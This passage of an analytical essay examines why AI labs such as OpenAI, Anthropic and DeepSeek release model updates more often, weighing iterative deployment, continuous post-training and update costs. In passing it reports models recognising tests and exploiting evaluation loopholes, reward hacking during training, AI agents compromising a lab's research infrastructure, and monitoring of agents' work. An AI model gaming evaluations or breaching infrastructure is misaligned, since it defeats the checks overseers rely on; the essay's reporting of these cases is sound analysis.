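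*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on April 26, is OpenAI's latest restatement of the case. In it, Altman called iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI had figured out. He wrote that society has to contend with each new level of capability, which "requires time". He also expected periods when developers would have to solve serious safety problems before going further. None of OpenAI's three statements since 2023 gives a release interval or a maximum size for a step.

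### Why small steps could be safer

The argument starts from the limits of testing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often recognize when they are being tested, and they exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities. This supports OpenAI's claim that laboratory tests are not enough, but it doesn't show that the public will find whatever the testers missed. Millions of users will soon run into a common fault, but a rare and dangerous ability may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

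*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes in its discussion of gradual release that a flaw in a weak model should do less harm than the same flaw in a stronger one. But smaller steps also mean more releases. Suppose a lab's capability grows by one unit a year, and it can release twice a year in steps of 0.5 or six times a year in steps of about 0.17. If every release is equally likely to contain a fault, and the harm from a fault is proportional to the size of the step, the expected harm over the year is the same either way. If the harm instead grows with the square of the step, the expected harm from six releases is a third of that from two.

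So the argument holds only if large jumps are disproportionately dangerous. This is plausible because safeguards designed for one model are more likely to fail on a very different one, but nobody has measured how risk changes with the size of the jump.

Finally, according to *Democratising AI* (2023), releasing stronger versions in stages can give people time and notice to adapt and to protect vulnerable systems. But shorter intervals do not slow progress. If research advances at the same rate, society faces the same capability at the end of the year whether it arrived in two releases or twelve.

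More frequent releases shorten the delay before the public sees what a lab can build. Releasing every 30 days instead of every 120 cuts the public version's average lag behind the best the lab could release from 60 days to 15. People learn sooner what is coming, which helps a government that needs something concrete to respond to. But they have less time with each version, and Altman said adaptation requires time.

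Economists disagree about how quickly AI should be adopted. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that if regulators discover harms only through real use, faster adoption is generally better because the harms are found earlier, especially if society can reverse the adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also assume that society learns about risks over time, but find that gradual adoption is best. If the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower when technical growth is faster.

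Both papers are about how quickly an economy adopts AI, so they bear only indirectly on how often a lab should update a model. They do suggest that the argument is stronger for developers who keep their models closed. OpenAI and Anthropic can withdraw a closed model from their servers, but nobody can recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

### Anthropic's change of approach

Anthropic has publicly described a deliberate move to smaller releases. When it launched Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2025, its chief product officer, Mike Krieger, told Bloomberg that the company had in the past been "too focused on only shipping the really big upgrades". The interview first appeared in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases More Powerful AI Model Ahead of GPT-5 Launch* (2025), and The Star reprinted it in full as *Anthropic unveils more powerful AI model ahead of rival GPT-5 release*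 (2025).

Opus 4.1 came two months after Opus 4 and scored two percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Krieger's remark suggests that Anthropic could have released improvements of this size earlier but chose to hold them for larger releases. If so, the long gaps between its releases in 2024 were partly habit, and it could shorten them without better technology.

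But the reason he gave was serving customers: "We're just making it better for people." Asked about GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later, he said other companies' plans were up to them. He did not mention learning from deployment or giving society time to adapt. The interview is good evidence that Anthropic chose smaller steps, but it doesn't show that safety was the motive. It doesn't rule out competition either, since a company can serve its customers better because they might leave, and few executives would admit to timing a launch around a rival.

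The release dates that followed only loosely fit a change of policy. The next Opus version came 111 days later, although Anthropic launched Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in the meantime, and the gaps between Opus versions did not shorten until 2026. A new policy that took several months to affect releases could explain these dates, but so could a growing number of product lines.

### How long a developer should wait

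*Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) derives a rule for spacing updates to any system that a developer retrains as new data arrive, such as a program that recommends medical treatments. Each retrained version is better on average than the one before, but it may be worse by chance. The developer fixes the update dates in advance, aiming for the highest average performance while keeping the expected number of updates that lower performance within a set limit.

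Suppose performance improves by *μ* (mu) points a week on average, and *σ* (sigma) measures the random variation in a single week. After *h* weeks the expected gain is *μh*. The random part has grown only to *σ*√*h*, because good and bad weeks partly cancel out. The chance that the new version is worse than the old one is then

P(worse) = Φ(−*μ*√*h* / *σ*)

where Φ is the share of a normal bell curve that lies below the given value. With an average gain of 1 point a week and a variation of 2 points, an update after one week has a 31 percent chance of making things worse. After four weeks the chance is 16 percent, and after sixteen it is 2 percent.

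Frequent updates carry more risk each time, and there are more of them. The expected number of harmful updates a year is

(52 / *h*) × Φ(−*μ*√*h* / *σ*)

The developer chooses the shortest wait that keeps this number within its limit. The table gives the results for two levels of random variation, with the average gain still at 1 point a week.

| Harmful updates allowed | One a year | One in 10 years | One in 100 years | One in 1,000 years |
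|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation of 2 points | 6 | 15 | 26 | 40 |
| Variation of 1 point | 3 | 5 | 9 | 12 |

*Weeks between updates, worked out from the approximation of Zhou and colleagues with invented inputs.*

A much stricter safety standard lengthens the wait less than one might expect. In the upper row, each tenfold reduction in harmful updates adds 9 to 14 weeks, rather than multiplying the wait by ten. More reliable training shortens the wait substantially. At one harmful update in ten years, halving the variation cuts the wait from 15 weeks to 5.

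Zhou and colleagues prove the general result for long planning periods. The best wait is approximately

*h* ≈ (2*σ*² / *μ*²) × [*L* − 1.5 log *L*], where *L* = log(*T* / *ε*)

Here *T* is the number of weeks in the plan and *ε* (epsilon) is the number of harmful updates the developer will accept over that time. Tightening this safety limit has a mild effect because *ε* appears only inside a logarithm. Reliability, the ratio of *μ* to *σ*, is squared.

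This is the best theoretical support for the idea that short release intervals can come from mature practice. A lab whose updates became twice as reliable could move from a release every three and a half months to one every five weeks without lowering its standard. The leading labs' release intervals have shortened by close to that much since 2024, but no lab has published the measurements needed to tell whether its updates have become that much more reliable.

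The theory from Zhou and colleagues also points to a risk that OpenAI's statements leave out, which is that a little bad luck can cancel the gain from a small update. They therefore consider small steps riskier, whereas iterative deployment is meant to avoid the dangers of large ones. The two views differ because they count different harms. Zhou and colleagues define a harmful update as one that lowers average performance, so a model that improved at everything, including hacking, would count as safe.

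The researchers also assume that deploying one version has no effect on how the next is trained, which removes the feedback at the center of OpenAI's argument. They acknowledge that they count harmful updates without measuring how bad each one is. The developer in their model cannot cancel an update that looks bad on release day. Real labs test each candidate before launch, which should allow shorter waits than the formula gives.

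In one of their simulations, with fairly reliable improvement and a strict safety limit, the best schedule captured 82 percent of the benefit of updating constantly, while the best fixed interval captured 53 percent. Most updates in the better schedule came when performance was rising fastest, so a careful developer would not necessarily release at regular intervals.

### Giving defenders a head start

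A model that gets better at everything can be dangerous for that very reason. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, which appeared in July, study a new model that can find security flaws in software and so helps both those who repair the flaws and those who exploit them. Their game has three players and works as follows:

1. The lab decides for how many weeks only defenders, such as software companies, may use the new model. Attackers keep the previous one until that window closes.
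2. The defender has to find a flaw, then build, test and ship a patch. Users take about nine weeks to install it.
3. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backward from a patch that the defender has already shipped.
4. The lab picks the window that gives the best result for defenders after subtracting the cost of delaying the public release.

When the attacker and the defender receive every model on the same day, better models hardly help the defender. As the shared model advances from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, attacks become about a quarter more frequent, while the defender's losses shrink by only 4 percent. The attacker has fewer steps to complete, and no model makes users install patches sooner. If the defender receives Mythos Preview 24 weeks early, attacks are about a fifth less frequent than with a simultaneous release.

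Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview through a program called Project Glasswing, and Mozilla used it to fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the public release. Some form of early access was the best option in 80 to 95 percent of the simulations for each of the four successive pairs of models that the researchers examined. How many weeks early access should last is much less certain. Five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated how good each model was at attack and defense, and the researchers had no public data on what a delay costs a lab.

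The paper offers little support for a series of small public releases. Smaller jumps in capability need shorter head starts, but releasing each improvement publicly gives it to attackers and defenders at the same time, which does badly in the game. Landolt and colleagues also model only a single release, leaving repeated releases and competition between labs to future work.

Even modest steps need a long head start by the paper's estimates. For the move from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the median head start was 11 weeks, slightly longer than the 73 days between the two launches. A lab could still follow this advice and release every month. With a 24-week head start and a launch every 30 days, defenders would have five or six unreleased versions at a time. The interval between public releases and the length of the head start are separate decisions, and the paper is about the head start.

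### A policy older than the speedup

OpenAI already had a policy of iterative deployment in 2023 and 2024, when its major releases were still months apart. Because the policy stayed the same, it cannot by itself explain why the average interval between them halved in 2025.

Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that the same policy calls for a different pace when circumstances change. If a lab wants every step to be the same size and its research begins to advance twice as fast, it has to release twice as often. Under the formula for the best wait, more reliable updates would also lead to more frequent releases. This is a good reply, but it makes faster progress or better training the cause of the faster pace. The policy then explains why the lab responded with more releases rather than bigger ones at the old interval.

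Outsiders can also check this reply by comparing capability gains between versions. If labs are holding the size of a step constant, those gains should be about the same as before. Smaller gains would mean that the labs had changed their policy, as Krieger said Anthropic had, or that something else was shortening the intervals between releases.

OpenAI's own safety rules are some evidence against the idea that it sped up releases for safety's sake. In April 2025, its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how the company tests for severe risks, listed "more frequent deployments" among four ways its environment was changing, and concluded that OpenAI needed evaluations that could keep up. This doesn't contradict iterative deployment, but it treats frequent releases as something safety work has to cope with, which would be an odd way to describe a precaution.

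In its 2023 statement, OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the downsides came to outweigh the benefits, and it named "accelerating an unsafe race" as one of those downsides. If competition is the main reason for short intervals between releases, iterative deployment as OpenAI first described it could be a reason to lengthen them.

### The dispute over GPT-2

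Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, objected to the company's 2025 account of its own history. OpenAI had attributed its caution over GPT-2 to the old belief that AGI would come in a sudden leap. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Brundage said no part of the decision had rested on that belief. OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each stage, which Brundage considered an early case of iterative deployment.

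The documents support him. He helped write the 2019 report, so he is not neutral, but years before the argument began it described releasing a smaller model, studying what happens, and then deciding about the next. Altman has since conceded part of the point. In 2026 he wrote that the worry about GPT-2, which he still called misplaced, had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. OpenAI also seems to have softened the disputed passage. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an apparently earlier wording that described the caution as "disproportionate". The current version has "outsized caution" and adds that OpenAI only "initially" held the model back.

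Brundage's larger concern was the burden of proof. He argued that if OpenAI remembers GPT-2 as a false alarm, its staff will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they delay anything, and will "otherwise, just keep shipping". Mowshowitz similarly argues that nobody knew beforehand that GPT-2 would turn out to be harmless, and that OpenAI released it in stages to find out while it could still change course.

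The two versions of the history imply different release schedules. In the 2019 version, a developer waits after each step until it has learned enough to continue, so the interval depends on how long the learning takes. In the version Brundage feared, a developer continues as soon as the next model is ready, unless somebody proves there is a danger.

### Whether labs learn from one release before the next

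OpenAI spent nine months releasing four sizes of GPT-2, while Anthropic made twelve releases in the nine months from February 5 to November 9, 2026. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) writes that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. Some recent gaps between releases are too short for such research. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol a week after GPT-6 Sol.

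When a lab develops several versions at once, lessons from one release take longer to shape a new model than the launch dates suggest. If a lab releases monthly by keeping six versions in progress, studies how people use a new version for a month, and then starts a model designed around what it found, that model will be the seventh release after the one it studied. The lab can make some fixes sooner by adding a filter or adjusting the last stage of training for a version already under way. Monthly releases can therefore incorporate lessons the lab learns quickly, such as a common way of tricking the model, but those that take longer to learn, such as the effect on schools or elections, will arrive many versions late.

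Anthropic had evidently planned its next models before it had learned much from Opus 4.1. The Decoder's *Anthropic prepares for GPT-5 by releasing its upgraded Claude Opus 4.1 model* reports that on launch day the company was already promising "substantially larger" improvements in the coming weeks. This is normal for a company with several models in development, but it means the date of the next launch was unlikely to depend on what users discovered in Opus 4.1.

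Some outside experts accept the principle but doubt that the labs meet its conditions. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time. That favors the recent pace over the old one, provided the changes are small. Trager was not convinced they would be, because some of OpenAI's new systems could differ greatly from anything it had deployed before. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, objected that gradual rollouts can expose the public to harmful capabilities before developers have dealt with them.

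Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current models, but only if developers also use it to work out when to stop. OpenAI also accepts limits, and wrote in 2025 that it might restrict a risky model to trusted users. Its *AI progress and recommendations* states that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them. The most direct evidence that labs time releases by what they learn would be a launch that a lab postponed because of what people had found in the previous version. Neither OpenAI's statements from 2023, 2025 and 2026 nor Krieger's interview gives an example.

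## The case that continuous post-training produces more point releases

A lab that wants to release a model every month or two needs an improved version each time, and neither competition nor a release policy can provide one. Post-training, the stage that follows training of the base model, may now produce improvements often enough to meet that schedule. If so, release intervals shortened mainly because better versions became available more often.

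### How developers make a point release

DeepSeek publishes its weights and has described one of its updates in unusual detail. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company explains how it made the version of that name, which came out in December 2025:

1. DeepSeek started from an existing base. It took a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, from its earlier V3.1-Terminus and trained it on about 946 billion more tokens, so that the model could adapt to a cheaper method of handling long texts.
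2. From the resulting checkpoint, it trained separate specialist models for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning and three kinds of agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a search engine.
3. The specialists generated example answers, and a single model learned from them. In each field it came out only slightly weaker than the specialist.
4. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning to all the fields together. This closed the remaining gap, and mixing the fields kept the model from losing one skill while it gained another.

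DeepSeek had already tried the cheaper method in an experimental version, V3.2-Exp. It gave that version the same post-training as V3.1-Terminus so any difference would come from the altered base. The two performed about equally. DeepSeek's *V3.1-Terminus Comparison Testing* shows that customers could still call the older version until October 15, 2025 and compare the two themselves.

This method suits frequent releases because a lab can, in principle, improve the programming specialist and merge it again without repeating the work on mathematics. Work in the other fields can also continue if one is delayed.

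The lab does need a steady supply of new tasks. For V3.2, DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 prompts. Its method of reinforcement learning, set out in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), shows why fresh tasks matter. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and on subjects like mathematics and programming a program scores them, for instance by checking the final number or running the code. Each answer *i* then receives an advantage:

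*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of all *r*) / (standard deviation of all *r*)

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the answer's score. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the question. So a lab has to keep finding tasks that its current model sometimes fails. But it doesn't need people to write out the solutions, which was one of the slower parts of the older method.

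### Why a better version is often ready

Reinforcement learning improves a model that already works. DeepSeek made R1-Zero, an experimental model, by training its V3 base model with reinforcement learning alone for 10,400 steps. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. DeepSeek could have stopped at almost any point and had a model that was better at mathematics than the one it started with. A lab in this position has to choose between releasing the model now and training it longer for a larger gain.

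A new generation gives a lab much less choice about when to release. For V4, DeepSeek changed how the model handles long texts, how its layers connect and which algorithm adjusts its weights. It then pretrained two models from scratch, on 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). It had to finish pretraining before it could train specialists and merge them, so stopping early would have left it with an unfinished base model.

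But a higher score does not make a model fit to release. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek turned the method into a product, R1, by adding thousands of conversational examples, a round of fine-tuning and a second stage of reinforcement learning. It used rewards based on human preferences for only the last 400 of that second stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, where a model learns to raise its score without giving better answers.

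An update can also take longer than planned. DeepSeek released the official version of V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, on July 31, 2026, 98 days after the preview. Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Flash Model as China's AI Race Intensifies* (2026) reported that the release had missed a mid-July target and that the larger V4-Pro was still not ready. The new V4-Flash kept the preview's architecture, and all its gains came from post-training. If DeepSeek always had a releasable candidate, it could have met the July target with a slightly weaker one. It may have chosen to wait for a better one, but the delay at least shows that post-training does not produce releases on a fixed schedule.

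### Eight versions from one base

Open-weight models are the best place to check how much developers reuse a base model, because their makers usually disclose this. The dates below come from DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026).

| Version | Release date | Days since previous | Starting point and main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | Dec 26, 2024 | 16 | New base |
| R1 | Jan 20, 2025 | 25 | V3 base, reinforcement learning for reasoning |
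| V3-0324 | Mar 24, 2025 | 63 | V3 base, new post-training |
| R1-0528 | May 28, 2025 | 65 | Same base as R1, new post-training |
| V3.1 | Aug 21, 2025 | 85 | V3 base with 840 billion more tokens, new post-training |
| V3.1-Terminus | Sep 22, 2025 | 32 | Fixes to V3.1 |
| V3.2-Exp | Sep 29, 2025 | 7 | V3.1-Terminus base with about 946 billion more tokens |
| V3.2 | Dec 1, 2025 | 63 | Same architecture as V3.2-Exp, more post-training |
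| V4 preview | Apr 24, 2026 | 144 | New base |
| V4-Flash-0731 | Jul 31, 2026 | 98 | Same architecture as the preview, new post-training |

*DeepSeek's main releases from V3 to the official V4-Flash.*

DeepSeek announced that V3-0324 uses the same base as V3 and changes only the post-training, according to a copy of the announcement posted by the Chinese blogger 苏米. Alibaba Cloud's *DeepSeek-R1-0528* gives the same account of the later R1. DeepSeek (2025) reported that V3.1 added 840 billion tokens of continued pretraining to V3. With the later training for V3.2, the total is about 1.8 trillion tokens in a year, or roughly 6 percent of the text used to train V4-Flash.

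DeepSeek released eight versions from one pretraining run over 340 days, an average of 49 days apart. Its next new base arrived 484 days after V3, so customers would have waited sixteen months if DeepSeek had released only when it had a new base.

These updates were substantial. V3-0324 raised the AIME score from 39.6 to 59.4 percent, and R1-0528 raised the AIME 2025 score from 70.0 to 87.5 percent. Part of R1-0528's gain came from longer answers, which averaged 23,000 tokens per question, up from 12,000. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis attributed most of R1-0528's improvement to additional reinforcement learning.

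V4-Flash made the largest jump. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, rose from 61.8 to 82.7 percent, according to a comparison published by NVIDIA. The preview of V4-Pro, a model more than five times larger, had scored 72.1 percent. Three months of post-training on the small model therefore improved performance on this kind of work more than using a much larger base model had.

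Other updates had mixed results. On DeepSeek's own tests, V3.1 without its reasoning mode fixed 66.0 percent of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, up from 45.4 percent for V3-0324, but its score on the 2025 AIME fell from 51.3 to 49.8. With reasoning on, V3.1 did slightly worse than R1-0528 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. A lab comparing candidates often has to decide which losses to accept, and a single overall score would hide that decision.

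Models can also be released in a different order from the one in which they were built. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training V3 on the output of an R1 model, although R1 came out 25 days after V3. DeepSeek evidently built the V3 base, trained an early reasoning model from it, and used that model to improve V3 before releasing either V3 or R1.

DeepSeek was already working this way in 2024, which complicates this explanation. From May 17 to December 26 of that year, it released a new version of its chat or coding model every 37 days on average. The average was 49 days from V3 to V3.2, and 53 days from V3.2 to the latest model update in the log, on October 17, 2026. Without the separate coding models, the 2024 average is 56 days. DeepSeek has not clearly sped up by either count. Its record is good evidence that post-training can sustain frequent releases for years, but not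 that it makes them steadily more frequent.

New base models may also be arriving sooner. In September 2026, 139 days after the V4 preview, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which it called the smallest model in a new architecture family. A new architecture usually means new pretraining, although DeepSeek changed part of the architecture for V3.2 by training an old base further. If V4.1-Flash does have a new base, better post-training is not the only thing shortening DeepSeek's cycle.

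### What outsiders can tell about GPT-5 and Claude 4

OpenAI and Anthropic say much less about how their versions are related. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls GPT-5.2 the latest model family in the GPT-5 series and describes its training data only in general terms, as public internet text, material from partners, and information from users and trainers. Models in a "series" could share a base model or only a name. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) describes the model as "an upgrade to Claude Opus 4", which would be true whether Anthropic retrained the old base or replaced it.

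A model's training cut-off, the date of the newest text it learned from, does not reliably show whether a release has a new base. Two versions with the same cut-off may well share a base, but a lab could also pretrain a new one on the same text. A later cut-off is also ambiguous, because a lab can add recent text to an old base through the kind of continued pretraining that DeepSeek used for V3.1. Testing what a model knows about events in each month has the same problem, and post-training that teaches a model to decline uncertain questions can also make it appear to know less than its predecessor.

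Prices are even weaker evidence of whether a release has a new base. Opus 4.1 costs the same as Opus 4, as one would expect if the two have the same size and base, but Anthropic may have just wanted to keep its prices stable. A price can also change when the model does not. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent on July 30, 2026, about three weeks after its general release, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*.

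The size of an improvement is no better a guide to whether a release has a new base model. The coding company Windsurf told Anthropic that, on Windsurf's test, the point release from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 brought about as much improvement as the change of generation from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4. An early tester quoted in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* thought that the "version bump undersells the jump in intelligence". V4-Flash gained 21 points on one benchmark from post-training alone.

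Using economics to predict what a lab would do requires knowing how much of its computing power should go to post-training. *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, put the best share between 20 and 90 percent. If it is near 20 percent, OpenAI would have reason to train a base model two or three times the size of GPT-4.5, its large model of early 2025. If it is near 50 percent, OpenAI might do better to keep GPT-4.5 and post-train it heavily. The group thought the AI companies themselves were probably unsure of the best share.

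The claim that point releases share a base model is plausible but unconfirmed for the two labs whose releases have sped up most. The main reason to believe it is that DeepSeek, with fewer resources, built its point releases on a shared base for a year and got large gains.

### A change that can happen only once

Segreto argues that the last halving of release intervals came partly from a "one-time unlock". Labs stopped saving improvements for a yearly flagship and began releasing them as they arrived. A lab can make that switch only once, so the next halving would need another cause, such as faster training runs or AI that automates research.

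A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a lab's best internal model improves by *g* points a month, and the lab releases whenever that model is *d* points ahead of the public version. The release interval in months is

*T* = *d* / *g*

If the model improves by 1 point a month and the lab waits for a gain of 12 points, the lab releases once a year. If the lab lowers its threshold to 3 points, it releases every three months, even though progress is no faster. The interval then stays at three months unless the model improves faster or the lab lowers the threshold again. The lab cannot keep lowering it, because at some point customers would not notice the gain and the lab could not justify another round of testing.

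DeepSeek's record fits this explanation well. It had switched to continuous post-training by mid-2024, and the intervals between its releases have stayed roughly level since. OpenAI's average interval halved in 2025 and then fell by only about a third in 2026, as we would expect if most of the effect came in the first year.

Anthropic fits this argument less well, since its average gap between releases roughly halved in 2025 and fell substantially again in 2026. A single switch should not produce two large drops unless it took effect gradually or came in the middle of the period. A switch in the middle is plausible, because Mike Krieger said in August 2025 that Anthropic had been too focused on big upgrades. The last three gaps between Opus versions were 42, 57 and 60 days, so they also show no further shortening. Three gaps are very few, but Segreto's argument will look considerably stronger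 if the next several stay near two months.

The argument leaves out improvements in post-training. Reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning appeared in late 2024 and early 2025, just before the two leading labs halved their intervals. If the new method raised *g*, the labs could have released more often without accepting smaller steps. This timing supports the post-training explanation more than it supports iterative deployment, which had been OpenAI's policy for years. But a lower threshold for release and faster progress could both have arrived in 2025, and release dates alone cannot separate their effects.

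### Why use every opportunity?

The main objection is that having a model ready to release doesn't give a lab a reason to release it. Judging by Krieger's remark, Anthropic used to hold improvements back. DeepSeek had a working method for updating V3.2 in December 2025, yet released no further V3 version in the 144 days before V4. Its staff and computers may have been busy with the new base model, or it may have judged another small update not worthwhile.

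Defenders of the explanation can answer that a lab needs a reason to hold back a better model, since every day of delay leaves customers with a worse one. This fairly describes most software companies, but it doesn't explain why the same labs held improvements back in 2023 and 2024, unless they had fewer of them or saw less benefit in releasing them.

Segreto argues that competition keeps labs from slowing down again, because a lab that did would lose its API customers within a quarter. On this view, post-training determines how often a lab can release, and competition gives it a reason to release that often.

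Competition may also be part of why the method improved. DeepSeek opens its V3.2 report by saying that closed models were pulling away from open ones, and lists too little spending on post-training among the causes. It then raised its own post-training budget to more than 10 percent of the cost of pretraining. DeepSeek expanded post-training to catch up with its rivals, so some of the releases that followed are an indirect result of the race. A developer without rivals might have built the same process, but with less reason to hurry.

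## The case that each update has become cheaper to make

Even a lab worried about rivals may hold back a better model that is ready if releasing it would cost more than it brings in. If the marginal cost of an update has fallen since 2024, labs would release more often even without new rivals or a new policy.

Most of the money spent on an update goes on computing power, staff time, evaluation and the launch. These costs have not all moved in the same direction.

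### Training compute

DeepSeek has published the clearest figures. It estimated that the final training run for V3 cost about $5.6 million and that the further training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $294,000, roughly a nineteenth as much. Both figures are based on a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, and neither includes salaries or earlier experiments.

An update that reuses an existing base model is cheaper than training a new base, but that was probably just as true in 2023, so it doesn't show that updates have become cheaper over time. DeepSeek's spending on updates rose. R1's extra training cost about 5 percent as much as V3, while post-training for V3.2, less than a year later, cost more than 10 percent as much as pretraining. OpenAI likewise said it used about ten times as much computing power to train its reasoning model o3 as it had for o1.

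The leading American labs disclose much less. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars to train" and that future models would be much bigger. Mollick's account, from March 2025, appears on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. By 2026, Zhang and colleagues were using a range of $100 million to $1 billion for the cost of a frontier training run.

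Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that the computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3, which came out less than three years earlier. In 2025 Epoch estimated that GPT-5 was probably an exception, taking less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had put more post-training into a smaller base model. Epoch expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6.

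GPT-5 is the best evidence that a leading lab found a cheaper way to make a better model, and it came out in the year OpenAI's average release interval halved. But it is only one model, and the estimate covers only training compute. OpenAI also had to pay for the experiments it ran to work out how to do the post-training.

### Staff time

AI tools have reduced the human work in some parts of model development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality.

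Some of the savings directly shorten model training. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little background, and in about two hours Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimated that the work would normally have taken two to three days.

The gain for research as a whole is much smaller than eightfold. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has argued that the gain is plausibly more than twofold.

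Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains how both the eightfold figure and a gain of about two could be right. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by

speedup = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

If writing code takes half of an engineer's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times faster. Even if the code appeared instantly, the job would be only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. This limit already affects Anthropic, where engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

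Less human time per update doesn't necessarily mean lower spending, either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organization was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. At $600 a day, that comes to about $150,000 over a working year. The top tenth each used more than $7,000 a day. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), published in November, reports that some researchers' coding agents were costing up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower than its list prices, but this is still a large expense that hardly existed in 2024.

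### Evaluation and launch

Evaluation has probably become more expensive. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release for two weeks. It also began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. In August it moved work on GPT-6 Astra into more secure environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

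A delay like this wastes less computing power if the lab can use its computers for something else. In the week after the August restrictions, the computing power that OpenAI gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but about 85 percent of the freed capacity went to other models. A lab with several models in progress can therefore keep its chips busy while one of them waits for safety work, although that work still has to be done.

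Labs also use AI to limit how much checking people have to do. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese account of figures Anthropic published in September, reports that the company's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of its agents' work each week and passes the 50 most urgent to people. The system supervises agents inside the company rather than testing models before release, but it suggests how a lab might test more versions without hiring testers at the same rate.

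Launching an update takes an AI company little work when customers can switch by changing a model's name in their software, but some of the work falls to those customers. 新智元 describes developers who had just finished adapting their software to Claude Opus 5 when Opus 5.5 arrived two months later. Some existing requests failed because the new model no longer accepted an old way of turning off its reasoning mode, and others behaved differently because Anthropic had lowered the default effort level.

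Customers who adapt to a new model can also save money. In an Anthropic demonstration, handling a support request cost 2.45 cents with Opus 4.8, 2.02 cents after a simple switch to Opus 5.5, and 1.83 cents once Anthropic's tool had rewritten the instructions. Developers also control how long they keep paying to run old versions. OpenAI issued nine retirement notices in the first nine months of 2026, covering more than 40 models and features, and scheduled GPT-5.5 for removal from ChatGPT less than six months after launch. Retiring versions quickly means a lab has fewer to maintain, but its customers have to retest their software more often.

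The dollar cost of an update has probably risen at the leading labs. But if the market for each update has grown faster than its cost, updates have become cheaper relative to that market, which could still explain the shorter intervals between releases.

### Why cost relative to revenue matters

A lab that releases often pays for many launches, while a lab that releases seldom spends more time selling an outdated model. Suppose each release costs *F* dollars, and each day that the public version falls further behind reduces the lab's daily profit by *k* dollars. Over an interval of *T* days, the lab pays *F*/*T* a day for releases and loses an average of *kT*/2 a day to being behind. The total is lowest when

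*T* = √(2*F* / *k*)

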